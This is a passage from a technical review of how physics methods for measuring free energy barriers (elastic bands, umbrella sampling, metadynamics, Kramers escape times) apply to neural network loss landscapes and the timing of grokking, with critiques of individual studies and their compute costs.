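| Network and data | Mean training loss at the ends | Highest on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest on the path | Rise in loss at β = 1 (nats) |
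|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 21.4% | 23.6% | 4,765 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 810 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 105 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 30.3% | 32.4% | 12,750 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.0050 | 0.0223 | 23.7% | 24.6% | 865 |

An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the paths between the deep networks are nearly flat by comparison. This surprised researchers in 2018, who usually pictured minima as the bottoms of separate valleys. But free energy depends on the total loss, not the mean, so the last column multiplies the rise in mean loss by the 50,000 training images. At β = 1, even the flattest path in the table rises by about 105 nats, which a Langevin sampler would practically never climb. At β = 0.01, the rise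 would be only about 1 nat, which the sampler could easily climb.

Draxler and colleagues attribute the low passes to spare capacity. Suppose two hidden neurons have swapped roles between the first network and the second. If the network needs both, neither can change its role gradually without causing errors. If there is a spare third neuron, it can first take over from one of them, which can then change without causing errors. This fits their finding that wider and deeper networks have lower passes. All their networks were ordinary classifiers that generalise, so the experiment does not show whether a similar path leads to a memorising solution.

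### Saddle points in small networks

In very small networks, one can find the passes exactly. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), Mehta, Zhao and colleagues studied networks that compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when the inputs differ. The networks had one to six hidden nodes and at most 32 parameters.

They first ran an elastic band between two minima. From each high point on the band, they climbed in one direction while descending in all the others until they reached a true saddle point. They then followed the steepest descent from both sides of the saddle to find which two minima it connects. They drew the results as disconnectivity graphs, trees in which each branch ends at a minimum. Two branches join at the lowest loss that a path must reach to connect their minima.

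The number of minima and saddle points grew rapidly with the number of hidden nodes, and a stronger penalty on the weights removed many of them. Two hidden nodes are enough to compute XOR, but in larger networks the solution that uses only two was a saddle point rather than a minimum. With six hidden nodes, the loss decreases from that point in four independent directions.

The calculations needed great precision because, in the network with one hidden node, one saddle point was only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ above the neighbouring minimum. Mehta and colleagues also had to penalise every parameter to remove completely flat directions. Both requirements make the approach hard to extend to large networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, all in the training set, so there are no unseen examples to distinguish memorising from generalising.

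### Narrow necks

A path with constant loss can still cross a free energy barrier. Suppose a narrow neck joins two wide low-loss regions, and a slice through the neck has e⁴⁰ times less volume than an equally thick slice through either region. A path of constant loss through the neck then crosses a barrier of 40 nats. An elastic band measures the loss only along a single path, so it cannot detect the neck.

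Measured in nats, the height of a loss barrier doubles when the temperature is halved, but the contribution of a neck with fixed walls doesn't change.

The energy along a path does not measure the volume around it. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (Gamst and Walker, 2017) gives an extreme example. Gamst and Walker built a network with 136 parameters by hand so that it produced a jagged curve, then trained 320,000 networks of the same shape on that curve. None of them reproduced it perfectly, and they typically learned a smoothed version. This happened even though elastic bands from the trained networks to the hand-built one were nearly flat until a steep drop at the end. Most of the trained networks lay 9.5 to 10.5 from the perfect solution. In 136 dimensions, the shell between those distances has about e³²⁰ times the volume of a ball of radius 1 around that solution.

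Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, looked for necks between image classifiers. They illustrate the idea with a valley whose loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley floor and g(y) is the curvature across it. At any fixed temperature, averaging over x gives

F(y) = ½ ln g(y) + constant.

The paper's formula lacks the factor of ½, which appears to be a slip in the derivation. Contributions from the different directions across the valley add up, so a rise in curvature of about 8% in each of 1,000 directions is enough to create a barrier of 40 nats.

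They connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with elastic bands. The loss inside the paths was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They then trained with SGD from points inside a path, moving the parameters back onto the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even though the loss rose slightly on the way. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes it.

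This is good evidence for a force towards flatter regions, but weaker evidence for a barrier between the two solutions. When Di Carlo and colleagues did not move the networks back, the networks left the path in other directions, so a wider route may exist nearby. The elastic band method selects paths for low loss, not width. The pivots also had only about 25 epochs of optimisation, compared with 200 for the networks at the ends, which may explain part of the difference in curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that necks might keep trained networks away from overfitted solutions, but they did not test this or calculate the height of any barrier in nats.

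### The double ratchet

Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, let two networks find their own way towards each other. Each starts from a different solution and moves by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler that Baldock and Marzari used. The program records the smallest distance d_min that the two have reached so far. If their current distance d is larger than this, it adds an energy of

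(k/2)(d − d_min)²,

where k is the strength of the spring. If they get closer, it adds nothing and updates d_min. The spring therefore resists moves apart without pushing the networks together, like a ratchet that turns only one way. The run ends when the two sets of weights point in the same direction. Zambon and colleagues took the method from simulations of protein folding.

The networks had 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, each connected to its own 20 inputs. Training adjusted only these 1,000 weights. Because no two neurons share an input, reordering the neurons does not produce equivalent copies of a solution, so the two networks need no alignment. The training examples were random inputs with random labels, so the networks could fit them only by memorising.

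With 1,800 examples, close to the most that gradient descent could fit, an ordinary low-temperature sampler stayed near its starting solution. The double ratchet still brought pairs of solutions together without crossing any significant loss barrier, and the networks made no training errors along the way. Straight lines between the same networks crossed high barriers. The meeting points from different runs were more similar to one another than the starting solutions were, and their energy (the loss plus a small weight penalty) was about 20% lower. Zambon and colleagues picture the low-loss region as a set of spikes connected by winding paths through a small centre.

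The loss barriers were small, so the ordinary sampler probably got stuck because suitable routes are rare. At a higher temperature, the sampler moved freely but stayed away from the centre, which also suggests a volume effect. Zambon and colleagues describe the centre as having a high free energy, but they did not calculate it. The ratchet cannot provide the value directly because the force it applies depends on the history of the run.

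With only 200 examples, Zambon and colleagues' sampler did not get stuck at any temperature they tried. At the lowest temperatures, even straight lines between the sampled solutions had no barrier. This agrees with the spare-capacity explanation of Draxler and colleagues. Zambon and colleagues also trained a similar network on about 820 photographs of cats and dogs. The low-loss region was again spiky, with a larger centre and more uneven barriers. They did not compare test accuracies, so the paths may not connect solutions that generalise differently.

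Paths between trained networks may also be unrepresentative of solutions in general. *Finding the right path* (Barbier, 2025) studies a single-layer network with binary weights in which nearly all solutions are isolated, so reaching one from another means flipping a sizeable fraction of the weights. The solutions that practical algorithms find belong to a rare group that forms connected paths. A free energy that sums over all solutions would mostly describe the isolated ones.

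### Methods for measuring the barrier

Chemists have several methods that account for volume as well as energy along a transition. The best established is umbrella sampling, which Kempkes and Pérez de Alba Ortíz (2026), in *Bayesian umbrella quadrature accelerates free-energy calculations across diverse molecular systems and processes*, describe as a series of separate simulations, called windows. In window i, a spring holds a collective variable q near a chosen value qᵢ, while all the other coordinates move freely. If pᵢ(q) is the distribution of q in that window, and the spring energy in nats is (κ/2)(q − qᵢ)², then

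F(q) = −ln pᵢ(q) − (κ/2)(q − qᵢ)² + Cᵢ.

Each window gives one piece of the curve, up to an unknown constant Cᵢ. The pieces must agree where neighbouring windows overlap, which fixes the constants. The multistate version of Bennett's method finds the constants for all the windows at once. Alternatively, one can use the average stretch of each spring to estimate the slope of F at ⟨q⟩ᵢ, which is approximately κ(qᵢ − ⟨q⟩ᵢ), and then integrate the slopes to recover the curve.

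Umbrella sampling on a network would need a variable that changes smoothly with the weights, because the spring's force depends on that variable's gradient. It would also need a reasonable starting network for each window. No published work appears to apply umbrella sampling to the weights of neural networks.

Metadynamics covers the whole range in a single run by adding small repulsive hills at the values of q already visited. In the well-tempered version, the hills shrink as they pile up. *MetaDNS* (2026) gives the final bias as

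V(q) = −(1 − 1/γ)F(q) + constant,

where γ is a number above 1 that the user chooses. With γ = 10, the bias cancels 90% of the free energy profile, so a barrier of 40 nats becomes one of 4 nats, and dividing the bias by −0.9 recovers F. The network would have to cross the barrier many times for the estimate to settle. It would also need very few collective variables, because the memory for storing the bias grows exponentially with their number, as Phillips and Cipcigan (2024) point out in *MetaGFN*. They use metadynamics to help train a generative network, but the hills act on the objects the network generates and not on its weights.

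No published work appears to apply metadynamics to network weights under that name. However, Zhang and colleagues ran a closely related method, Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, on a transformer. Junghans and colleagues showed that the two methods can be identical.

Transition path sampling finds crossings between two states without needing a collective variable to drive the system. It starts with one trajectory that leads from the first state to the second, picks a moment on it, and reruns the motion from there with new noise. If the new trajectory still connects the two states, the program can keep it and repeat the process. For a network, this would require a clear definition of both states and a noisy training rule that can also run backwards in time. Langevin dynamics at equilibrium meets the second requirement, but AdamW does not. The method produces a collection of typical crossings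 rather than a free energy curve. These crossings could still help identify a good variable for umbrella sampling, as the short paths of Töpfer and colleagues did for retinal.

*TATi-Thermodynamic Analytics ToolkIt* (2019) suggested using free energy calculations and transition path sampling to obtain simpler descriptions of neural networks. In *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling*, Mair, Rose and Garrahan (2022) applied transition path sampling to weights in order to train ensembles. They treated a trajectory of up to 32 slightly different networks as an ensemble that makes predictions together, and favoured trajectories with a low total loss. With 2,048 MNIST images, the best ensembles reached 100% training accuracy. A follow-up, *Minibatch training of neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (2023), has the same aim, and neither paper looks for transitions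 between two kinds of solution.

Mair and colleagues also found that the chance of accepting a new trajectory falls exponentially with both its length and the size of the network, which would be a problem for such a search. They dealt with length by changing one network in the trajectory at a time, but they had no comparable remedy for size.

### Umbrella sampling between a memorising and a generalising solution

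The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed would be a good first case for umbrella sampling, because they identified the five frequencies it uses after grokking. The sampling variable could be q, the share of the variation in the network's output scores that these frequencies account for. This is better than test accuracy because it changes smoothly with the weights. It should be small for a network that has only memorised its examples and close to 1 after grokking. Computing q requires input pairs that were left out of training, but not their correct answers.

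The calculation could go like this:

1. Save the network at many points during one grokking run. Both solutions then come from the same random start, and the saved networks provide starting points for the windows.
2. Choose a temperature low enough for the sampled networks to keep fitting the training pairs, and a Gaussian prior in place of weight decay.
3. In each window, run Langevin dynamics with the spring attached to q.
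4. Check that neighbouring windows overlap, and add windows where they do not.
5. Combine the windows into a single curve F(q).

The spring has to be stiff enough to hold the network on top of the barrier. Suppose F rises by 40 nats over a distance of 0.1 in q and then falls symmetrically. If the hump is a parabola, its curvature is 8,000. With κ = 2,500, the network would slide off the top. With κ = 40,000, it would stay there, and q would vary by about 0.005 within each window.

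*Free energy profiles for chemical reactions in solution* (2025) spaces the windows by this natural width, 1/√κ, which would mean about 200 windows here. Neighbouring distributions would then share about 62% of their area where F is flat. *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* (2026) recommends an overlap of only 10% to 30%, so half as many windows should be enough. With a spacing of 0.01, the overlap would be about 32% on flat stretches and 26% near the top of the hump.

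The overlap between neighbouring windows has to be tested over the whole range. With κ = 10,000 and a spacing of 0.02, the overlap on flat stretches would still be 32%, but near the top of the barrier it would fall to about 2.5%. The barrier would push the samples in neighbouring windows away from its top, leaving gaps where its height has to be measured. Errors also build up from window to window. If each of 100 links between windows has an independent error of 0.3 nats, the free energy difference between the two ends is uncertain by 3 nats.

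Neighbouring windows can overlap well in q and still sample different kinds of network, because a barrier may not show up in q, just as it may not show up in test accuracy. One check is to run every window twice, once from the memorising side and once from the generalising side. If the two runs settle at different weight norms, for example, the norm needs to become a second variable.

The variable q might well need this help, because it rises both when the rotation mechanism grows and when the memorised answers fade. Nanda and colleagues found that these happen at different times. A full grid with 100 values of each variable would need 10,000 windows. Kempkes and Pérez de Alba Ortíz reduce the number by placing each new window where it should most improve the estimate. For the two angles of alanine dipeptide, 63 windows placed this way gave a more accurate surface than a regular grid of 100.

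## Predicting how long a network stays in a memorising solution

Chemists use a short formula to calculate the average time a molecule takes to cross a barrier from the barrier's height. Three recent papers apply the same kind of formula to grokking. The formula works only if random noise carries the network out of the memorising solution. If the training rule pushes the network out steadily, the delay follows a different law.

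### The Arrhenius and Kramers laws

In 1889, Svante Arrhenius proposed that the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. In terms of the mean waiting time τ, his law is

τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T),

where ΔE is the height of the barrier above the starting state and T is the temperature in units of energy. The ratio ΔE/T is the barrier in nats. The law does not give the value of τ₀.

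Hendrik Kramers derived τ₀ in 1940 for a particle that follows Langevin dynamics. The version for many dimensions, the Eyring–Kramers law, is

τ ≈ (2π/|h|) √(|det H_pass| / det H_start) exp(ΔE/T).

H_start and H_pass are the matrices of second derivatives of the energy at the bottom of the starting basin and at the lowest pass, and h is the one negative curvature at the pass. The square root compares the widths of the basin and the pass. If the pass is narrower, its curvatures are larger and the wait is longer. Free energy combines energy and volume, so the wait is roughly proportional to exp(F_pass − F_start).

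The law has several conditions. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) derives it in the limit of weak noise, where the particle settles near the minimum long before it escapes, so the barrier must be at least several nats high. The noise must also have the same strength everywhere and in every direction, and the steady force must be the slope of a single energy function. If it isn't, a more general function called the quasipotential replaces the energy, as *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) explains. The formula also gives a wait of zero or infinity if any curvature at the minimum or the pass vanishes, and Berglund and Gentz (2008) derive a corrected τ₀ for such cases in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*. Neural networks have many flat directions, so the simple formula for τ₀ is rarely safe to use.

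A particle that has settled in the basin has the same chance of escaping in the next minute however long it has been there. The waiting times therefore follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Comparing the spread of grokking times with their mean is a useful test of whether networks leave the memorising solution in the same way.

### The same end states with different waits

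Suppose that in two networks the generalising solution has a free energy 20 nats below that of the memorising one. The barrier is 5 nats above the memorising solution in the first network and 30 nats above it in the second. If τ₀ is 10 steps in both, the first network generalises after about 1,500 steps on average. The second takes about 10¹⁴ steps, or 12,000 years at a million steps an hour. The waits differ by a factor of e²⁵, about 72 billion, although the free energy difference between the two solutions is the same in both networks.

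The 20-nat difference does fix the ratio between the forward and return waits. Measured from the generalising solution, the barriers in the two networks are 25 and 50 nats high, so in both networks returning to the memorising solution takes e²⁰ times as long as leaving it.

Kozyrev uses the law to explain why grokking takes longer with less data. He assumes that each added training example removes a fixed share of the region where the network starts its search, while the free energy of the transition state barely changes. The barrier then falls by a fixed number of nats per example, and the delay falls exponentially with the size of the training set.

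The best data on this come from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026). Kataria trained small networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings, 297 of which grokked. The time to generalise was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the training fraction, so going from 30% to 97% of the pairs shortened it by a factor of about 11, equivalent to lowering a barrier by 2.4 nats. For addition modulo 113, that increase takes about 8,600 extra examples, so each would remove only about 0.03% of the starting region. Kataria fitted a power law rather than Kozyrev's exponential, but four training fractions are too few to distinguish the two with any confidence.

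### Lakkapragada's test

Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy difference between the end states predicts the wait. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. For each of these he estimated the free energy before and after grokking from the loss and the local learning coefficient. His hypothesis was

waiting time ∝ exp[b (F_before − F_after)], with b positive.

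A plot of the logarithm of the waiting time against the free energy difference had a negative slope and a low R², so the difference explained little of the variation in waiting time. He considers the slope consistent with his hypothesis.

The signs do not fit together. Grokking should lower the free energy, which makes F_before − F_after positive, but Lakkapragada states that it is negative. The formula also predicts a positive slope whichever sign the difference has. There are two ways to read the result:

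- If he plotted F_before − F_after as defined, networks with a larger drop grokked sooner. This contradicts the formula, although chemists often find such a pattern among closely related reactions, where a more stable product tends to come with a lower barrier.
- If he plotted F_after − F_before, networks with a larger drop took longer. This agrees with his description of the hypothesis in words, but there is no obvious physical reason to expect it.

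The plot omits the 332 networks that did not grok. Some might have grokked with more training, so the sample leaves out the longest waits and the slope could be biased. The free energies are also imprecise. With 1,124 training pairs, an error of 1 in the local learning coefficient shifts the free energy by 7 nats.

He repeated the test on toy models of superposition, tiny networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. These networks go through several transitions in one run, and he located the transitions by finding large drops in the smoothed training loss. The slope was positive across 60 networks, but it became negative when he used a simpler way of locating the transitions, and he calls the experiment inconclusive. He leaves measuring the barrier itself to future work.

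### Escape from a deliberate trap

Ibrahim Talha Ersoy and Karoline Wiesner trapped networks in a poor solution and measured how long they took to leave, as they report in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a linear network with three layers of weights and data with two features, for which the correlations between input and output were 0.9 and 0.8. The loss included a weight-decay penalty, also called an L2 penalty. If the network learns a feature of correlation a with strength s, that feature contributes

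E(s) = ½(s − a)² + (3/2) μ s^(2/3)

to the loss, where μ is the strength of the penalty.

Near s = 0 the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so s = 0, where the network ignores the feature, is always a local minimum. When μ is small enough, there is a second minimum where the network has learned the feature, with a barrier between the two. As μ increases past a critical value, the second minimum disappears and the network abruptly loses the feature. This is a first-order transition, and each feature has its own. The formula gives critical values of 0.35 and 0.41, close to the 0.36 and 0.42 that Ersoy and Wiesner observed.

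To trap a network in a solution without the weaker feature, it was first trained at μ = 0.361, just high enough to remove that feature. Training then continued with SGD at μ = 0.32. The network did not learn the feature for about 5,500 epochs, then learned it suddenly. A network that started without either feature needed more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, while one that started from random weights needed about 10 epochs.

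They then varied the temperature T, which they took to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, because larger steps and smaller batches both make training noisier. They used batches of 64 and five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, and averaged the escape time over 50 random seeds at each rate. The logarithm of the average was nearly linear in 1/T, as the Arrhenius law predicts, with an R² of 0.991. This is the most direct evidence so far of thermal escape in a network. However, even a delay proportional to one over the learning rate would give an R² of about 0.91 at these five rates. They also did not vary the batch size, so the assumed dependence of temperature on batch size is untested.

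The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculate from the loss. The difference in curvature between the minimum and the pass can't explain this gap, as they suggest it does, because curvature enters the Eyring–Kramers law through a square root that doesn't depend on temperature. It therefore moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The calculated barrier also seems to be wrong. At μ = 0.32, the formula for E(s) has its pass at s ≈ 0.09, not at the stated 0.41, and the barrier is about 0.028. The barrier implied by the slope is then about five times the calculated one, and an error in the temperature scale could explain that difference.

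A more serious problem is that, at μ = 0.32, the same formula gives a lower E when the network ignores the weaker feature (0.320) than when it has learned it (0.340). The learned state has the lower loss only when μ is below about 0.295, or about 0.30 using the observed critical value. The networks therefore seem to have escaped from the more stable state to the less stable one, although Ersoy and Wiesner describe the learned state as the global minimum. Unless the learned state has much more volume, thermal noise should send a network back to the first state more often than out of it. One figure caption gives μ as 0.03, at which the learned state would clearly be more stable, so the value of 0.32 may be a mistake.

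A further experiment looked more like grokking. The network trained on only 25 examples, and its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs before falling sharply. But the stated batch size was again 64, more than the number of examples. Unless the program drew examples with replacement, every step used the whole training set, so there was no batch noise to cause the escape.

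None of these networks memorised its training data, because a linear network cannot fit 25 noisy examples exactly. The trap is a state in which the network has yet to learn a feature. Ersoy and Wiesner argue that memorisation is not an essential part of grokking. They report no escape times for nonlinear networks, but they cite earlier work that found similar first-order transitions with sigmoid and tanh units when the penalty changed, which suggests that nonlinear networks have metastable states too.

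### Why SGD noise is not thermal

The temperature formula comes from matching SGD to Langevin dynamics. Suppose the gradients of individual examples vary with variance σ² along some direction. The average over a batch of B examples then has variance σ²/B, and a step with learning rate α adds random motion with variance α²σ²/B. A Langevin step at temperature T adds 2αT. The two are equal when

T = ασ²/(2B).

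Doubling the batch size halves the temperature, which raises a barrier of 5 nats to 10 and makes the network stay in the memorising solution about 150 times longer.

The match would be exact if σ² were constant, but it varies with direction and with the network's weights. In a memorising solution, σ² nearly vanishes because the network fits every example almost perfectly, so the gradient on each one is close to zero. This leaves little noise to help the network escape.

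Mori and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for squared error, the time a network takes to leave a minimum depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the losses at the pass and at the minimum, instead of on their difference. A rise from 0.1 to 0.101 is almost the same size as a rise from 0.000001 to 0.001, but the logarithms of the ratios are about 0.01 and 6.9. Ersoy and Wiesner reply that their straight line still holds with this correction. This is plausible for their data, which are too noisy for the loss to approach zero, but it would not apply to a network that has memorised its examples.

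Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, go further and call the Langevin approximation inadequate. They studied deep linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. They proved that, with a small enough L2 penalty and learning rate, SGD can jump from a solution of higher rank (one that uses more independent features) to one of lower rank, but never back. Langevin dynamics would allow jumps in both directions. SGD cannot return because each layer's gradient, including its noise, is multiplied by the weights of the other layers. If a feature has weights near zero in every layer, almost no noise reaches it, and the penalty keeps pushing it towards zero.

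Ersoy and Wiesner observed the opposite, a jump from one feature to two. Their penalty was strong, so the theorem may not cover their experiment. The two results therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but they conflict on whether noise can restore a feature the network has lost. Repeating the trap experiment with artificial Gaussian noise instead of batch noise would show how much the kind of noise matters. Wang and Jacot also acknowledge that their jumps can take extremely long, and they had to raise the penalty and the learning rate in their experiments to see any jumps.

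Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026) defend the Langevin approximation in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*. They derive an equation for the random motion of networks trained with Adam and report that, late in training, the gradient noise becomes small and nearly equal in all directions. Their evidence is that the mean and variance of the noise strengths across directions both fall exponentially. This shows that the noise shrinks, but not that it becomes nearly equal in all directions, because shrinking noise would lower the variance even if some directions stayed ten times noisier than others.

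Even if the noise is uniform, the delay need not be the time taken to cross a barrier. Luo and colleagues predict a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate and to the strength of the penalty. They predict that it depends only weakly on batch size, whereas under the Arrhenius law the dependence would be exponential. They report that experiments on two nonlinear networks agreed with these predictions.

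### Drift caused by weight decay

Weight decay provides a steady push that requires no noise. Once a network has memorised its examples and the gradients are small, each step multiplies the weights by about 1 − αδ, where δ is the strength of the weight decay. The squared weight norm V then shrinks exponentially, and the time it takes to fall from its value at memorisation to a threshold V* is

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2καδ).

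The factor κ is 1 for plain SGD and smaller for AdamW. With α = 0.001, δ = 1 and a tenfold drop in V, the delay is about 1,150 steps for κ = 1 and 4,800 for κ = 0.24.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, measured κ = 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. They fixed κ and V* from one combination of settings and predicted the delays in 26 other runs, delays that differed by up to a factor of 41. The average error was 17.7%, about the same as the variation between random seeds. No one has predicted grokking delays this accurately from a barrier. In a separate test, the researchers froze the norm or switched off weight decay after memorisation. None of the six altered networks grokked, while all three unaltered ones did.

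In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), mostly the same researchers held the norm at a chosen value throughout training. Networks grokked at every value within 15% of the norm at which they normally grok, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. Freezing the norm at its much higher value after memorisation may therefore have delayed grokking beyond the end of the run instead of preventing it. These networks trained on all their examples at every step, so the exponential delay occurred without batch noise and is not in itself a sign of thermal escape.

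The formula does not hold everywhere. In Kataria's much wider range of settings, the time to generalise scaled as the learning rate to the power −0.50 and the weight decay to the power −0.64, whereas the formula predicts −1 for both. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* also cites earlier work in which networks grokked without weight decay while their norm grew. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that the delay can scale as 1/(αδ) both in models with fixed features and in models that learn new ones, so this scaling does not reveal whether a network is learning new features.

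The spread of Kataria's grokking times also fits drift better than escape. With five random seeds for each of ten combinations of settings, the standard deviation was typically 8% of the mean and never more than 18%. A memoryless escape would give 100%. Crossing about 160 equal barriers one after another would also give 8%, so the spread does not rule out many small barriers. But Kataria trained on the whole training set at every step, so there was no batch noise to carry the networks over them. The spread would be more informative for networks trained with small batches, or for Ersoy and Wiesner's 50 escape times at each learning rate.

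### Swapping parameters at random

If a network is stuck, a better way of moving it should shorten the delay. Simulations of glass also get stuck, and physicists speed them up by swapping the identities of distant particles. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the equivalent on a one-layer transformer learning x² + y modulo 67. Their group had earlier proposed that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass.

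Their program, SAM-Swap, works alongside Adam:

1. Over the last 20 epochs, compare the length of the path that each layer's parameters have taken with the distance they have actually moved.
2. If the path is nearly straight, pick random pairs of parameters in that layer and swap their values. The number of swaps is 1% of the number of parameters in the layer.
3. Undo the swaps if they raise the training loss above its value at the very start of training.

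When training included randomly swapping weights, networks generalised after about 650 epochs on average, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Chan and colleagues had tuned each method's settings for speed. Adam evidently quickly repaired the damage the swaps did to what a network had learned.

This is strong evidence that disturbing a network can shorten the delay, but weak evidence that the network was behind a barrier. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the parameters gave a similar speed-up, so the swaps are not essential. The rule for accepting swaps is also far looser than in a true Monte Carlo simulation. An untrained network that guesses evenly has a loss of about 4.2 per example, or roughly 13,000 nats over the training set at β = 1. At that temperature, a standard rule would almost never accept a rise that large from a memorised solution. SAM-Swap does, so each round of swaps is more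 like a partial restart than a thermal move.

Chan and colleagues also measured how networks move without these disturbances. Under AdamW, the distance a network moved in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold during the first 100 epochs, and its path became almost straight once it had memorised its examples. Copies of a network given tiny random nudges stayed alike for longer if they branched off later in training. The researchers interpret these results as the arrested motion of a glass. But weight decay would also produce a slow, straight path by pushing the network steadily in one direction, and random hops over barriers would be expected to produce a more crooked path.

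Varying the strength of the added noise could distinguish between these explanations. If the network has to cross a barrier, halving the standard deviation of the noise cuts the temperature to a quarter and raises a barrier of 5 nats to 20, so the wait would be about three million times longer. If the network only has to diffuse across a flat region, the wait would be about four times longer. If weight decay is the main thing moving the network out of the memorising solution, the wait would hardly change. Chan and colleagues report results for one strength large enough to speed up grokking and for one too small to affect it, so this comparison remains to be done.

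## Which parts carry over from molecules to networks, and at what cost

The compute these measurements need depends more on the method than on the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues spent thousands of GPU-hours mapping a transformer with about 215,000 parameters (calculated from its layer sizes). A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the local learning coefficient of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, in about 3.5 GPU-hours. The coefficient describes only the surroundings of a single solution, unlike the map, which covers every solution within its walls.

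### Compute used so far

| Method | Quantity | Largest network (parameters) | Test labels | Result | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic integration (Baldock and Marzari) | Free energy around one solution | 13,970 | No | Differences | 28 runs of 100 stages per network |
| Random rays (Scherlis and Belrose) | Volume around one solution | 31 million | No | Differences | 3,000 rays for a small network |
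| Sphere sampling (Bae and Jeong) | Low-loss volume at each distance | About 2,500 | No | Differences | 2.7 million estimates in one experiment |
| Local learning coefficient (Urdshals and colleagues) | Rate at which the low-loss volume shrinks | 6.9 billion | No | Leading term of a difference | 3.5 GPU-hours |
| Wang–Landau, continuous weights (Zhang and colleagues) | Entropy at each training loss and test accuracy | About 215,000 | Yes | Differences, and barriers along those two variables | 2,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours per map |
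| Wang–Landau, binary weights (Pakman and colleagues) | Density of states near zero training error | 151,862 | Yes | Differences within a 10-point range of accuracy | 274 to 645 hours on four or six GPUs |
| Elastic band (Draxler and colleagues) | Highest loss on one path | DenseNet-100 | No | Upper limit on the loss barrier | About one training run per path |
| Escape times (Ersoy and Wiesner) | Mean wait in a trap | 170 | No | Barrier height | 250 training runs |

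Yang and colleagues applied the continuous Wang–Landau method to networks with up to 1,005,001 parameters, but the compute required is most clearly documented for the transformer maps. The map for x + y took 60 million updates by each of eight walkers. At about 100 GPU-hours per million updates, that is roughly 6,000 GPU-hours, or two months on the four GPUs that Zhang and colleagues used. The map for x² + y took about 8,000 GPU-hours. Training the same transformer for 10,000 steps with AdamW takes 12 minutes on one GPU, so the map for x + y took as much GPU time as about 30,000 training runs.

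The sampling took a lot of compute because it ran 480 million updates across the eight walkers. Each update took about 0.045 GPU-seconds, less than the 0.072 for one step of AdamW.

For the binary networks, Pakman and colleagues ran one walker on each GPU, so the totals were between about 1,100 and 3,900 GPU-hours. These runs covered only 10 points of test accuracy and six values of the training error. Mapping the full range would have taken far more GPU time.

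### How the cost grows with the network

Zhang and colleagues state that the compute their algorithm needs is proportional to the number of parameters. They mean the compute per step, and the time per step probably scales this way only for networks large enough to keep a GPU busy. The binary networks all ran at about 1.5 million steps per hour, even though the widest had twice as many weights as the base network. Zhang and colleagues also report the same time, nearly 4,000 hours on faster GPUs, for each of their three fixed-norm maps, although the layer sizes imply that those transformers ranged from about 17,000 to 215,000 parameters.

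The number of steps grows too, because a larger network has a wider range of entropy to cover. Suppose a rare kind of solution requires every parameter to be twice as precise as a common kind does. The rare kind then has ln 2, or 0.69 nats, less entropy per parameter, a gap of 69,000 nats for a network with 100,000 parameters and 690,000 nats for one with a million. The running estimate of the entropy starts flat, and each update raises it by a limited amount, so covering a range ten times as wide takes about ten times as many updates of the same size. Larger updates would speed this up but leave larger errors to correct later.

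Moving across the range also takes longer. A walk that flips binary weights accepts a move to a more common kind of network with probability g/g′, so it seldom gains more than a few nats of entropy in one step. Its losses must balance its gains in the long run, so it seldom loses more than that in one step either. Crossing a range of R nats therefore takes on the order of R steps if the walk goes straight across and R² if it wanders. Momentum and gradients can make the path straighter.

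The binary networks give some idea of how the number of steps actually grows. Doubling the number of weights by widening the network multiplied the steps per walker by 1.4 to 2.1, and going from 300 to 600 training images multiplied them by 1.1 to 1.6. The number of weights is not the only factor, because the deeper network had only 324 more weights than the base network but needed 1.1 to 1.7 times as many steps. Some runs used four walkers and others six, which makes them harder to compare. The number of steps might have grown faster if the range of accuracy had not been fixed at 10 points.

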